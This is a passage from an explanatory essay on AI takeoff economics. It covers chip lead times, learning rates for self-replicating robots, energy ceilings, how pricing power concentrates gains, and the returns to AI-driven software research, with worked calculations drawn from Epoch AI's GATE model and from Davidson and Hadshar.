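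New chips also take time to reach buyers. Better software improves every chip a company already owns, whereas better hardware helps only with new purchases. *GATE* cites a study of 635 chip factory projects in which production began 1.6 to 2.2 years after construction started. A three-year takeoff leaves time for about one new round of factories, so cheaper chips can contribute less to a faster takeoff.

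*GATE* also makes rapid expansion expensive. By its default formula, adding a quarter to the world's stock of computing within a year costs twice the normal price of those chips, and doubling the stock costs ten times the normal price. These costs are too high for recent years. Computing power grew about 2.6-fold in a year, which would have meant a premium of about 24 times, far more than buyers paid. The 2026 shortage supports the idea that rapid expansion raises prices. But the premium in *GATE* uses up resources, whereas a capacity rent goes to the seller, who can spend it on more factories.

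Epoch AI leaves sensitivity tests to users, who can change the inputs in an online version of the model.

### Robots that build robots

AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, estimate what would follow. AI would first direct human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then take over the work, including building more robots, and eventually machines at the atomic scale would replace the robots. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that the paper is a rough research note. They guess that with today's machinery the robot stock might double in about a year, though in one passage they write "a few years".

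If robots become twice as easy to make, the same stock of robots can copy itself in half the time. How quickly growth accelerates therefore depends on the learning rate. Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy data on robots, so they used figures from other industries, many of them from Nagy and colleagues' study of 62 products. The learning rates and total times in the table are derived from Davidson and Hadshar's figures.

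| Source of the figure | Doublings needed to halve cost | Learning rate | Time for all doublings, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, according to the investment firm ARK Invest | 1 | 50% | 2 years |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% | 4.8 years |
| Top of Davidson and Hadshar's likely range | 5 | 13% | 7.7 years |
| Slowest chemical and energy products | 10 | 7% | 15 years |

The last column looks odd, because it gives a finite time for an endless series of doublings. With a learning rate of 20%, the first doubling takes 1 year, the second 0.8, the third 0.64 and so on. These add up to 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 years. With a learning rate of 10%, they add up to 10 years. In general,

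total time = length of the first doubling ÷ learning rate.

An error in the learning rate therefore leads directly to an error in the forecast. If half of an apparent 20% learning rate comes from the passage of time, as in the wartime data, the forecast based on production alone would be ten years instead of five. Progress that comes with time would shorten the ten years somewhat.

The learning rate matters less early on.

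| Learning rate | Years until 1,000 times as many robots | Years until a billion times as many | Length of the 30th doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.5 | 5.0 | 14 hours |
| 10% | 6.5 | 9.6 | 17 days |
| None | 10 | 30 | 1 year |

A time trend would also produce a boom, but a slower one. If the work needed to build a robot fell by 20% a year regardless of how many were built, a stock of robots that initially doubled once a year would take about nine years to grow a billionfold. At that point, the stock would still take about seven weeks to double.

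The figure for the whole economy comes from a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which tracked cumulative research spending instead of units produced, so it isn't really an experience curve. Davidson and Hadshar use it by assuming that robot research doubles each time the number of robots does. They think this is roughly reasonable, because twice as many robots supply twice as much data and can run more experiments. The assumption becomes harder to believe as doubling times get shorter. On the 20% curve, the tenth doubling takes seven weeks, so research would have to double in seven weeks too.

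### What would stop the doublings

Davidson and Hadshar expect energy to run out before materials. In their view, shortages of materials have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes, used less or mined better. They also note that the human body consists of abundant elements such as carbon and oxygen. Their ceiling is 100 trillion robots, a billion times the number of humanoid robots built so far. They assume that the robots run on 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth and use 100 watts each, about as much as a human body.

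Energy supply would probably slow the growth well before that ceiling. *GATE* puts the world's current energy use at 5 × 10^20 joules a year. Robots at 100 watts each would use that much after about 21 doublings. On the 20% curve, the remaining nine or so doublings would take 16 days, and the energy supply would have to grow about 600-fold in that time. In the online discussion of *The industrial explosion*, one reader objected that, because of the energy involved, a solar-powered factory would take longer to copy itself than Davidson and Hadshar estimate.

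Learning would also have to speed up every step. If half the time for the first doubling went on steps that never got faster, such as waiting for concrete to set, no doubling could take less than six months. With a 20% learning rate on the rest, 30 doublings would take 17.5 years instead of five. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that one kind of equipment with a flatter curve could hold back everything else.

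Robot production is now growing much more slowly than the forecasts assume at the start. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot output doubles about every three years, averaged across robot types. The supply of precision reducers, the gear units that robot joints need, limits humanoid production to about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times current output. Output can't rise much above its trend until new factories open. If the first doubling took three years instead of one, the five-year total would be 15.

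### Who gets the growth

A company that owns its chips and factories plans its growth around what they cost, while other companies plan around the prices they are charged. *GATE* can't represent this difference because a single planner makes every decision in the model, which has no prices or competing firms. Epoch AI acknowledges that the model therefore can't show how market concentration would affect companies' decisions to release or hold back their AI.

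Google gets about 2.5 times as much computing speed per dollar from its own chips as a customer gets from Nvidia's GB300. If prices kept falling as fast as costs, that advantage would stay at 2.5 times, which equals less than five months of progress at recent growth rates. If costs kept falling at the recent pace but a shortage kept prices flat, Google would get 8 times as much per dollar as a customer after three years and 18 times as much after five. SpaceX's Falcon 9 may already show this pattern, since SpaceX has expanded launches for its own satellites while barely changing the advertised price.

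Robots that build robots would make the effect stronger. A robot that can help build another within a year is worth more to its owner than one that can only sweep a warehouse. An outside buyer would have to pay more than the robot is worth to the owner for expansion, so the price could stay high even if the cost of making robots fell sharply. The main limit is that the owner still has to buy land, ore and electricity from others. If the owner competes with other buyers for these, their prices rise and some of the gains go to the sellers.

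Forecasts of AI's abilities and forecasts of its effect on the economy therefore need different prices. Davidson separates the two because regulation or a lack of equipment could delay the economic effect of an AI that already exists. High prices can also delay it. An AI counts as able to "readily" automate a task only if organisations would profit from using it, so the same model could meet that test for the company that owns the chips but not for a customer who rents them. A forecast based on the owner's costs would be roughly right about how fast the leading company grows, but far too optimistic about how soon everyone else benefits.

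Davidson also expects a faster takeoff to leave less time for AI to spread around the world, which makes it more likely that power ends up with a few companies or countries. In Forethought's podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether one leading country could outgrow the rest of the world combined. High prices would widen such a lead even if the technology weren't secret.

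Market power could also speed up research. *GATE* can optionally model companies that invest too little in research because rivals benefit from their discoveries. A dominant seller keeps more of the benefits of its discoveries, so it has more reason to pay for research, even if it passes on less of the gains to customers.

### Growth from software alone

Some forecasts don't depend on cheaper chips. Davidson expects AI that matches people at every cognitive task to multiply the effort going into software research more than tenfold. Software efficiency was already doubling about once a year, so Davidson thinks AI could go from human level to far beyond it in under a year, mainly by running better algorithms on much the same chips.

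Whether such growth speeds up or fades depends on a ratio like the one for hardware, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of researchers. On a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so growth speeds up if the ratio is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. *GATE* reports an estimate of about 1.25, only just above that threshold, from fields such as computer vision and computer chess. Its own model doesn't include this loop directly, because research in it depends on money rather than on the number of AI researchers.

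The main objection is that researchers need chips to test their ideas, as Whitfill and colleagues assume in their model of AI's time horizon. If the number of chips is fixed, more researchers have to share the same experiments. Suppose experiments supply a share s of what research needs, and the number of experiments can't grow. The return then falls to 1.25 × (1 − s), so if s is more than a fifth, it drops below 1 and the acceleration fades.

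The reply is that better algorithms also reduce the computing that experiments need. If the computing needed for a useful test falls as fast as software improves, the same chips can run more tests, and the return stays at 1.25. AI researchers might also choose better experiments or learn more from small ones. This works for ideas that researchers can test on a small model, but not for ideas that matter only at full scale, because the largest training run still uses most of the chips for weeks or months however good the software is. Nobody yet knows how many important ideas matter only at full scale, and the return falls below 1 if the fixed share exceeds a fifth.

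Chip prices would still matter a little, even to a lab that owned its chips or had long contracts for them. If market rents doubled, its costs would stay the same, but it would give up more revenue by using chips for research instead of serving customers.
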